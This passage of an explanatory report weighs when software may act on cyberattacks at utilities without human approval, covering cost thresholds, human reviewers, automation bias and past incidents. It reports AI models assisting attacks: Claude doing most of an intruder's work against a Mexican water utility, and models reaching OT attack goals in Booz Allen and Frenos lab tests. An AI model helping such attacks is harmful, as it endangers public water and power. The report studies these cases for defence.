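| How likely is an attack on this site? | Better data, but only in part |
| How much factory damage justifies an hour without water on a ward? | A decision by someone accountable |
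| Should a small town wait so that a city recovers sooner? | A decision by someone accountable |

A utility's managers are entitled to decide how to weigh its repair bills against its lost income. CCE makes this explicit by requiring the organisation's decision makers to approve the team's list of worst events. The managers have a weaker claim to decide when the harm falls on people outside the company, who did not appoint them and often cannot change supplier. An elected government, or a regulator acting under its laws, has a better claim because the public can hold it to account. Engineers and clinicians should supply the facts, but their expertise doesn't give them the authority to choose between two groups of people. A software company doesn't have that authority either, although its default weights will determine the choice if nobody changes them.

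Existing law covers part of this. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe an Australian act that requires operators in 11 sectors to register assets and manage risks, and a US memorandum under which a different agency sets cybersecurity requirements for each sector. These duties can make the facts easier to compare, but they don't determine whether the crew should go to the hospital or the factory.

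The responsible body should set the priorities before an attack, because there will be no time to consult the public during one. It can publish the general rule, such as hospitals before industry unless stored water removes the danger to patients, and keep the list of sites confidential. The utility can store the approved weights separately from the engineering estimates. If a new drill halves the estimated recovery time, its staff can then update the ranking without changing the weight given to patients relative to industrial equipment.

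## Which responses can run without human approval

A utility can also decide in advance which responses its software may carry out without human approval. That decision depends largely on how easily staff could undo a response and whether it affects the physical process.

| Response | How staff undo it | Possible harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | Close it | A few minutes of staff time |
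| Collect evidence | Nothing to undo if the software only copies logs | Active scanning may disturb old equipment |
| Block a network address | Remove the block | A supplier loses its connection |
| Lock an account | Unlock it | An operator can't log in during an emergency |
| Isolate an office computer | Reconnect it | One person stops working, or many if it is a server |
| Cut the link between IT and OT | Reconnect after checks | The office loses plant data, and the plant loses remote support |
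| Stop or change a process | Restart, perhaps over hours or days | Lost service, damaged equipment, injury |

The order is only approximate, because even collecting evidence can disrupt equipment. Some tools do it by sending a message to every device on a network and recording the replies. By 2005, one such sweep had set a robotic arm moving while someone was in the room, though out of its reach. Another had frozen a control system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In a third case, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the SCADA system and locked up that system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. People chose to run these tests, and newer equipment may tolerate them better. But *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) still describes industrial systems as sensitive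 to unexpected traffic, and software that scanned the plant at every sign of a threat would do so far more often than a consultant.

Staff may be unable to reverse some changes to a controller. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout, working with AI, left a controller unusable while testing an attack. A defensive tool that rewrites controller software could do the same damage.

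Few operators seem to have worked out which automated decisions carry such risks. In a survey sponsored by Nozomi Networks, which sells OT monitoring, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations.

### Approval, veto and full automation

An operator can choose a level of automation for each response. With approval before action, the software proposes a response and waits for an authorised person to agree. With supervision and a veto, it announces what it will do and goes ahead after a set time unless someone stops it. With full automation, it acts at once and informs staff afterwards.

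Approval and veto differ most when nobody answers. Suppose the software at the fictional town utility selects a modem to disconnect at 2 a.m., while the on-call engineer is asleep. If disconnection requires approval, the intruder stays connected. If the engineer has only a five-minute veto, the software disconnects the modem at 2:05. If the engineer answers within five minutes on half of all nights, the system is fully automatic on the other half. A veto therefore suits responses that the utility could tolerate by mistake. It is a poor safeguard for stopping a pump, which should not happen just because nobody objected.

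The utility can also limit a permission without withdrawing it. For example, the software might be allowed to block an address for 30 minutes but need approval to extend the block, or to isolate up to five office computers an hour but need approval to isolate more.

### When acting is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *B* the loss avoided by acting on a real one, after subtracting the cost of the response itself. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is better than doing nothing, on average, if:

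*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

With invented figures, the thresholds for isolating a laptop and shutting down a plant are very different.

| Response | *C* | *B* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1.0% |
| Shut down a plant | $2 million | $5 million | 29% |

The hypothetical detector in the first section had a precision of 1.7%, with nine true alarms and 526 false ones a year. That is precise enough to justify isolating a laptop automatically after each alarm. Over the year, the utility would avoid $450,000 in losses, and false alarms would cost it $263,000. Staff may still demand exemptions, because about ten laptops would be isolated by mistake each week. If every alarm shut down the plant, the utility would avoid $45 million in losses, but false alarms would cost it more than $1 billion.

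The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but an operator can often check first. Let *D* be the extra loss if a real attack continues during the check. If the check costs little and identifies every false alarm, acting at once is better only if:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Suppose a 20-minute check costs $40,000 when an attack on a laptop is real, because the intruder spreads to other machines in that time, and $500,000 when an attack on the plant is real. Acting without a check is then the better choice when the probability of a real attack exceeds 1.2% for the laptop and 80% for the plant.

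This matters for an alarm that is 60% likely to be real, which is about the precision a second test achieved in the first section. Shutting down the plant immediately would be better than ignoring the alarm, but checking first is better still. An immediate shutdown has an expected cost of 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000, from false alarms, whereas checking first has an expected cost of 0.6 × $500,000, or $300,000, from delay, so the operator should spend the 20 minutes checking. People who check alarms also make mistakes, which reduces the value of asking them and lowers both thresholds somewhat.

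Faster attacks increase *D*. If an intruder could do all the damage within 20 minutes, *D* would equal *B*, and the plant's threshold would fall from 80% back to 29%.

### Where the rule stops working

Operators should first exclude responses that could make the plant unsafe and then compare the costs of the rest, because an average in dollars is a poor basis for choosing an action that may injure someone. The set of unsafe responses can change by the hour. Stopping a pump may be harmless when the tank is full, but when the tank is low it may cause the water mains to lose pressure, which can let contaminated water in. A detector that reads only network traffic has no data on the tank level, so its output alone cannot establish whether stopping the pump is safe.

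Rare, very large losses make the threshold uncertain as well. The $2 million cost of a mistaken shutdown could be an average, where 99 in 100 shutdowns cost $1 million and the other damages equipment and costs $100 million. If the true chance of damage is one in 20, the average rises to about $6 million and the threshold from 29% to 54%. The operator would struggle to tell which rate is right, because even at one in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten past shutdowns would all have passed without damage.

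Rare losses can also lower the threshold. If one real attack in 100 would cause an extra $500 million of damage that a shutdown would prevent, *B* rises from $5 million to $10 million and the threshold falls to 17%. A shutdown is still not justified at 1.7%, but at 40% the decision depends on the operator's estimate of the rare loss.

The value of *p* can change too, because attackers may learn how the system responds. An intruder who knows which alarm stops the pumps can try to set it off, and the defence may then cause the outage. Past precision is then a poor guide to the next alarm.

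### How fast attackers moved in 2026

The strongest argument for letting software act without human approval is that a person may be too slow. Several attacks and experiments in 2026 are relevant to this argument.

One was an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, described in *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped to investigate. Dragos analysed more than 350 artifacts, mostly AI-generated scripts. An unknown intruder got into the utility's office network in January, as part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations, and used Anthropic's Claude model for most of the technical work. Within hours of gaining access to that network, Claude had identified a server that might lead to the plant's control systems, although the intruder had shown no meaningful knowledge of OT.

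The attempt to get into that server failed, and Dragos found no new industrial technique and no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. The AI did cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours. That is a good reason to investigate office intrusions quickly, but a person can still approve a response within hours. Dragos also says it has not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. It sells monitoring for control networks, so it has a commercial interest in recommending better detection there, but not in playing down the threat.

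*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) warns of another campaign, in which attackers were using AI-generated scripts to study and gain access to Siemens controllers at US sites. The US agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing for later disruption, and reported no physical effects from this activity. They say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts, but they don't measure how long an intrusion takes.

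The scripts also imitated legitimate monitoring tools, so software that automatically blocked anything resembling the scripts might block the plant's own monitoring. The advisory recommends looking for controller changes that have no matching work order, a check that depends on local records.

Laboratory tests provide the most direct evidence of attack speed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives in an isolated network that the consultancy Booz Allen built to resemble a factory. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, so the 20-minute check assumed above would have finished too late.

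That test does not show that an AI system could do the same at a working plant. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect. Neither account says whether the 16 minutes include the time spent waiting for approval. Defences delayed or blocked some actions, and in one run a local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models found another way.

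The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan an attack on a simulated industrial target. It gave them information about the target, the access they already had, the actions available and an objective, and they had to arrange the steps into a working plan. Key4biz's *Come l'AI aiuta a pianificare attacchi cyber a reti elettriche e idriche* gives success rates of 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% for the three best models, and between 17.9% and 31.9% for three other frontier models. The best non-American model with openly available weights reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that some models left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown that a model could find a target or carry out an attack without human direction. A high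 score means that attackers can prepare faster with the model's help, and this preparation may happen before the defender has anything to detect.

In 2026, attackers caused physical disruption at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and at a British gas-turbine plant, which was offline for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. In August, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) described the disruption as limited so far.

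This evidence is a good reason to automate responses on office networks, where the Monterrey intruder was first and where mistakes do little harm. It is a much weaker reason to let software change a physical process, because containing the intruder earlier leaves more time to decide about the plant. A utility whose controllers are directly on the internet doesn't get that extra time, which is one more reason to take them off it.

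A better trigger can also make fast action safer. Booz Allen says that in its tests, defenders triggered containment within seconds of an AI attacker touching a decoy. The company sells this defence, but the principle is sound because staff have no reason to use a decoy, so it should raise few false alarms. If a decoy raised four alarms a year, three from the utility's own network scans and one from an intruder, its precision would be 25%, far above the threshold for isolating a laptop.

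### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, an automatic update to CrowdStrike's attack-detection software, Falcon, crashed Windows computers. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the error. The update contained patterns for recognising suspicious behaviour. These patterns were defined with 21 input values, but the program that interpreted them received only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. One of the new patterns required a particular value there, so the program tried to read it, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed the computer. The tool that checked updates before release missed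 the mistake because it was also designed for 21 values.

CrowdStrike said it had relied on tests from March, its checking tool and previous successful releases, according to a statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. None of those releases had used the faulty part of the program, so their success was no evidence that it worked.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on US hospitals by checking which of their internet services stopped responding. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They found 1,098 affected services, of which 239 related directly to patient care, such as access to records and scans. Where they could measure recovery, most services were back within six hours, but 7.8% took more than 48. The method detects services that went offline but doesn't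 measure harm to patients, and some staff may have had other ways to reach the records.

In the outage, automatic distribution let a single error reach millions of machines before anyone could stop it. This was not a failure of AI. CrowdStrike says the faulty content was separate from the AI models in its software, and no program had mistaken a harmless computer for an infected one. But a faulty detection model distributed the same way could cause a similar outage if it mistook a common program for malware and isolated every computer running that program.

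The earlier cost figures are for errors that happen one at a time. Losing one laptop for a morning might cost $500, but losing 2,000 at once could stop the utility's work and lock staff out of the tools they need for repairs. Reversing the action can also become much harder. CrowdStrike's repair needed someone at each affected machine. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 computers would take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts.

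CrowdStrike now releases this content in stages, starting with a small group, and lets customers choose when and where to install it. However, machines in later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks. An operator can similarly limit automatic responses by capping how many machines the software may isolate in an hour. A fast-spreading attack would also reach the cap, and someone would then have to decide quickly whether to lift it. But a sudden attempt to isolate hundreds of computers is unusual enough that a person should review it, whatever the cause.

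### Safety systems that already act alone

Some hazardous plants have separate safety instrumented systems that already stop a process without human approval. Each has its own sensors, a logic unit and devices such as shut-off valves. If the pressure in a boiler passes a set limit, the system closes the fuel valve, whether the cause is a stuck valve, an operator's mistake or an intruder.

The rule derived above helps explain why engineers accept this. If a mistaken shutdown costs $2 million and a necessary one prevents a $1 billion explosion, shutting down is worthwhile whenever the probability of an explosion is above 0.2%. High pressure is also direct evidence of danger, while unusual network traffic is only indirect evidence of an intruder, who may not be able to cause an explosion.

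Designers can reduce both false and missed shutdowns with several sensors. In a common arrangement, the system acts if two out of three sensors exceed the limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a false high reading. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single sensor. The same calculation applies to sensors that miss a real rise in pressure. Three copies of a learned model would not bring the same improvement, because they would make the same mistakes on the same data.

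The logic is also simple enough to test fully. Three sensors that each report "high" or "not high" can produce eight combinations of readings, and engineers can check the response to every one. They repeat tests during the system's life and review any change to the limit. Blakely's detectors, by contrast, read 143 channels at the sodium facility. Even if each channel could only be high or low, there would be about 10⁴³ combinations. Nobody specified the right answer for each, because the model derived its boundary between normal and abnormal from past data. Retraining can move that boundary, and the plant may change without the boundary being updated.

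Another problem is that some AI systems are unpredictable. Booz Allen (2026) describes the reasoning of language-model agents as non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different answers. Many anomaly detectors give the same answer every time once trained, but that alone would not make them suitable as safety systems, because they lack a limit that an engineer can trace to, for example, the strength of a boiler.

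Safety systems also need a safe state to move to. For a boiler, this usually means shutting off the fuel. A water utility may have no equivalent, since stopping the pumps can endanger the public. Software that stopped them at every suspected intrusion would act as fast as a safety system but could leave people less safe.

A learned model can still control equipment within limits that fixed logic enforces. For example, the utility might let it slow a pump while a separate interlock rejects any command that would lower pressure below a set minimum. The worst result of a mistake then depends mainly on the interlock, which engineers can test. But the interlock has to check every command that could reach the pump, including those sent directly to the pump's controller.

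Intruders may try to change the safety logic itself. The August advisory warns that attackers with access to controllers could manipulate interlocks and emergency shutdown systems, and the models under threat include safety controllers. Operators should therefore not give response software permission to alter these systems, because an intruder who took over the software would gain that permission too.

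### The pumping station at 02:10

When someone logs in to the fictional town utility's pumping station at 02:10, the tank still holds nearly six hours of water. A 20-minute check adds little to the loss, so the utility has no reason to let software restart the controller or change how the pumps run. An engineer should make those decisions after looking at the tank level.

The software can open a ticket and copy the modem and server logs immediately. Blocking the unfamiliar address is also easy to reverse, but if the login came from a contractor, the block might interrupt a change to the controller halfway through. The utility could let the software block the address automatically on nights with no scheduled work, and require a telephone call first on other nights. The software could disconnect the whole modem unless someone objects within five minutes, provided a crew can reach the station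 in time to run it by hand.

The answer could change if 30 stations raised the same alarm at once, as might happen in a wave like the one in Minnesota. Disconnecting every modem would contain the intruder but leave operators unable to monitor any of the 30 tanks from the control centre. BlastWave, which sells security products for such systems, credits trained operators and tested manual procedures with helping the town of Braham to recover. A utility can find out in a drill how many stations its crews could run by hand. If they could manage only ten, the software should not be able to disconnect 30 without approval, however high it rates the probability that the attack is real.

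## What human reviewers add and where they fail

Engineers who approve or reject an automatic response often have information that the software lacks. The engineer on call at the fictional town utility may know about maintenance work and contractors' visits, and also that one pump has run hot since its last repair. A technician at the station may hear the rattle of a pump drawing in air while its flow reading still looks normal. Staff may also know who would suffer from a mistake, such as a dialysis patient at the end of a line who is not listed in any asset register.

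In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) recorded how often analysts in a large university's working SOC changed an AI's verdict. They gave the analysts a language-model assistant and compared its draft reports with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts used at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single rule, which fires on connections to a tunnelling service, and the analysts knew that students commonly set up such tunnels on their own devices.

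Nobody checked independently whether the analysts were right. They lowered the severity of the verdict on 34 tickets and raised it on only two. Local knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could a habit of closing alerts too readily. Either might lead analysts to miss an intruder who used the same tunnelling service.

### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

In theory, a reviewer who is not influenced by the AI's answer makes a system much safer. If an AI misses 20% of attacks, and the reviewer checks everything it clears but fails to catch 17% of the attacks it missed, only 3.4% of all attacks get past both.

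*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested that assumption with 167 professional security analysts. Each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdicts and could read its reasons, while a control group of 52 worked without it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted one in each analyst's queue, a malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared, with a plausible reason attached.

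Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. At a 46% miss rate, 9.2% of attacks would get past both the AI and the reviewer, nearly three times the figure above.

The agent's verdicts also helped analysts recognize harmless emails. When it correctly cleared one, 86% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed, compared with 65% of the control group who judged the same kind of email harmless. False "malicious" verdicts made little difference, since 54% of analysts accepted them and 48% of the control group made the same mistake without the agent. Analysts therefore seem to have checked the agent's alarms more carefully than its verdicts that an email was harmless.

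The table applies these rates to 1,000 emails that the agent has cleared, assuming that 50 are malicious. This assumption matches Bono's statement to the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Who reviews the cleared emails | Harmless emails flagged | Malicious emails missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 |
| An analyst who sees the AI's verdict | 133 | 23 |
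| An analyst who does not see it | about 330 | 8 or 9 |

Bono recommends the first arrangement because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. That may suit an office with thousands of reported emails. But by the same figures, an analyst who sees the verdict catches 27 of the 50 malicious emails, and would catch another 14 or 15 if it were hidden. Hiding it would also add about 14 false alarms for each additional attack caught. At 20 minutes each, those would take less than five hours to review, which is worthwhile if the attack could reach a plant.

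Bono works for Microsoft and was testing its product, but commercial interest is unlikely to explain a finding that the product's errors mislead analysts. The trial covered emails, so the rates may differ for alarms from a plant.

### How widespread automation bias is

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from earlier experiments that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. People are most likely to monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do in a control room.

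Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that people's trust in a system should match what it can do. By that standard, the analysts in Bono's trial had reason to give weight to a verdict that was right 95% of the time, but they should not have let it replace evidence in the email that most unaided analysts noticed.

The rate of automation bias varies a great deal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports it in about 7% of cases in a pathology study. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for members of the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so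 took extra effort.

Expertise may offer some protection against automation bias, but operators should not assume that experienced staff are immune. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to be careful. However, Bono's participants were professionals whose pay depended partly on accuracy, and the false verdict still raised their miss rate by 29 percentage points.

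### How many alarms a person can check

The first row of the table below corresponds to the 50 detectors in the first section, which produced 72 false alarms a day, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. The last row corresponds to 3,000 alerts a day. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large companies can exceed that volume.

| Alarms per shift | Work at 5 minutes each | At 10 minutes | At 20 minutes |
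|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 100 | 8.3 hours | 16.7 hours | 33.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 167 hours | 333 hours |

If each of 1,000 alarms took 10 minutes to review, the SOC would need 21 people on every shift. Fuchs cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace.

AI can reduce the time analysts spend on each alarm. The three heaviest users of the university's assistant had median ticket-closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved these analysts 30% to 50% of their time, but they relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. A 40% saving would shorten the 24-alarm shift from eight hours to 4.8.

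Reviewers' average workload doesn't show the peaks. If 30 pumping stations raise an alarm at once and one engineer spends ten minutes on each, the last alarm waits nearly five hours. An approval rule can also leave reviewers too little time to check each action properly. Someone who must approve 200 actions in six hours has 1.8 minutes for each, too little to phone a contractor.

### Alert fatigue and rare attacks

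Alert fatigue is a decline in attention after many alarms, most of them false. Norway's warning system for critical infrastructure illustrates conditions that can produce it. NUPI's *Why AI and Automation Do Not Equal Better Security* describes interviews with analysts who work with such systems. The sensors generate many alerts, most of them false, and the analysts rely on experience to sort them, which one called "gut feeling".

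People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one in 100 did, they missed 30%. Investigating an alarm differs from searching a picture, so these percentages may not apply. But real attacks made up only 1.7% of the hypothetical detector's alarms, close to the rate at which the volunteers did worst.

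Staying attentive for long periods, which psychologists call vigilance, becomes even harder if the AI handles nearly everything, because the reviewer is then watching for its occasional mistakes, which may be rarer than the attacks.

Tests in a simulated control room suggest that reducing the number of alarms can help where AI advice does not. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed the results of 87, in four groups:

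1. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures.
2. The second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms.
3. The third also had procedures on the screen.
4. The fourth also had an AI that detected faults early, explained their consequences and suggested steps to recover.

In the two simpler faults, the group with AI advice recovered faster than the group with the same setup but no AI. In the third, which set off a flood of alarms, AI advice did not significantly improve error rates or outcomes, but filtering the alarms reduced errors compared with the basic setup. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. It also tested equipment faults, not attacks.

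### Whether explanations improve decisions

Designers often try to prevent over-reliance by having the AI explain its output. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | What the person saw | Correct decisions | Average time |
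|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A probability bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reasons | Two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual | What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Hybrid | A probability bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The style of explanation clearly mattered, but every participant received one, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether explanations are better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also does not report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong recommendations. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person who always agrees with it scores 80%. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise accuracy just by increasing agreement, while making the AI's mistakes harder to catch. Rajhans did find that novices trusted written reasons too much.

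Bono's trial separates the two. The analysts who saw the false verdict could read the reason for it, and Bono had told them how often the agent was right. They still missed the malicious email far more often than analysts who had neither.

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) found that participants in a simulated SOC were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations when they were worded assertively, even if the participants had been sceptical before. It also reported that early mistakes by the AI led to lasting distrust. This second finding is weaker because all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so differences in trust may come from the participants themselves.

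Showing reviewers the original evidence may work better than giving them reasons. The university's analysts distrusted the assistant's written summaries of its searches, so Banstola and colleagues made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts could then confirm a search result without repeating the search. The median similarity between the assistant's drafts and the analysts' final reports rose from 50% to 96.7% after the change, but the 50% figure comes from only three tickets.

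However, reuse measures agreement, and a real result can still be irrelevant. On one ticket, the assistant looked up a malware sample that the alert mentioned only as background, then reported it as if it were on the computer. An analyst has to check both that the evidence is real and what it refers to.

Another approach is for the AI to give operators evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool that does this in a power-grid control room, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. They expect this approach to reduce both over- and under-reliance on the AI, but report no measurements of its effect.

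### A pump in Illinois

People can also misjudge an incident without any help from AI. On 8 November 2011, a repairman examining a failed pump at an Illinois water district found a Russian network address in the control system's logs, beside the username of a contractor, Jim Mimlitz. As Fox News' *The Russian Water Pump Hack That Wasn't* recounts, the information went to the US Environmental Protection Agency and then to a state intelligence centre. The centre issued a report two days after the discovery. According to ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), a US government bulletin, the centre's report alleged that an intruder in Russia had switched the system on and off until the pump burned out.

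Mimlitz had logged in himself while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. He told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up quickly if investigators had called him. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reports that a later Senate investigation also concluded that the login was legitimate. Zetter's *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (2011) says some news stories had already called it the first reported destruction of US infrastructure by a hacker. Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump* says DHS's intelligence office had repeated the claim to Congress.

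Several organisations handled the report, but passing it on added no evidence. Asking Mimlitz where he had been in June would have explained the Russian address. The five-month gap between the login and the failure was also a good reason to doubt that the login had caused the failure.

### A set point in Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back. Three days later the county sheriff announced that someone had broken in through remote-access software, and a federal advisory that week also described unauthorised access.

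In 2023, however, Al Braithwaite, who was city manager during the incident, said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. This does not establish that the employee was responsible, so the cause remains disputed.

A reliable record could have shown whether the command came from the plant's own keyboard or a remote session. Officials needed to know this before they announced an attack, but the operator could act without knowing because the new set point was dangerous whoever had entered it.

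### The first Triton shutdown

The opposite error occurred at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, when attackers installed the Triton malware on its safety controllers. Part of the plant shut down in June. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said in 2019 that the controllers' manufacturer had examined the equipment and blamed a mechanical fault. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network, and investigators found the malware only after a second shutdown in August. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 attributes both shutdowns to the malware.

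A fault was a reasonable first guess, because safety systems trip far more often for mechanical reasons than from attacks. But Gutmanis described other warning signs, including antivirus alerts and unusual remote sessions on the engineers' workstations. An equipment specialist who examined only the controller would not have seen them.

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence could change the judgement. Suppose that one unexplained shutdown in 500 is due to an attack, and that similar security alerts accompany 80% of attacks but only 1% of ordinary faults. Once the alerts are known, the probability of an attack is:

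(0.002 × 0.8) / (0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14

The probability rises from 0.2% to about 14%. A mechanical fault is still the more likely explanation, but 14% is high enough to justify examining the network before restarting the plant. Someone has to combine the two kinds of evidence, but in many organisations the security team and the plant engineers keep separate records.

### Loss of skill

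Reviewers can catch an AI's mistakes only if they can still do the work themselves. Towards the end of the university study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This indicates reliance on the assistant, though not necessarily a loss of ability. The SOC's managers allowed only more experienced analysts to use the assistant, to reduce the risk that users would overlook its errors. The SOC also trains students, who learn by investigating alerts. If an AI took over the routine alerts, new analysts would have fewer chances to gain experience.

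Better evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

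Something similar could happen at a water utility whose crews rarely run a station by hand. The loss might go unnoticed until an attack forced them to.

### Designs that keep people alert

One remedy for over-reliance on AI is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, with 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's recommendation and explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so an operator may meet resistance from reviewers.

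Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer does not remove a reviewer's bias towards that answer. Every participant in *What is Human in Judgment?* judged first, including the cadets and members of the public who then followed wrong advice. An operator should therefore record the reviewer's first judgement and investigate disagreements, instead of letting the reviewer quietly switch to the AI's answer.

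Regular manual work can also help reviewers notice automation failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulator while doing other tasks. Those who took over the monitoring task for ten minutes noticed significantly more of the automation's failures afterwards than those who never did. A SOC could do something similar by rotating analysts through periods without AI, or by hiding the AI's verdict on a random tenth of alerts. At 24 alerts a shift, the second option would mean two or three unaided investigations.

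Analysts may prefer dividing tasks between people and software to sharing every decision with the software. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts, who favoured either fully human or fully automated handling and showed little interest in anything in between. Their preference does not show which arrangement catches more attacks.

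Operators can measure how often reviewers miss attacks by mixing realistic fake alerts in with the real ones. Some of the fakes should carry a false "harmless" verdict from the AI, as in Bono's trial. If analysts behaved as they did in that trial, they would miss about 18 of 40 of these when they saw the AI's verdict and about seven when they did not. At one test per shift, 40 results would take 40 shifts.

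Seeding tests also means analysts see attack-like cases more often. If 1.7% of alarms are real, adding one test to 24 alarms raises the share of attack-like cases to about 5.6%. In the visual search experiment, people missed fewer targets when targets were more common, so the tests might improve detection as well as measure it, though this would need checking in a SOC. The software should identify each test as soon as the analyst has made a decision, before anyone disconnects a modem or sends a crew to a pumping station.

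## When an operator has grounds to trust the system

A vendor may tell the fictional town utility that its detector is "97% accurate". The utility could not test that claim at a pumping station, because it has no task, place or period attached, and accuracy means little when attacks are rare. A testable version would be:

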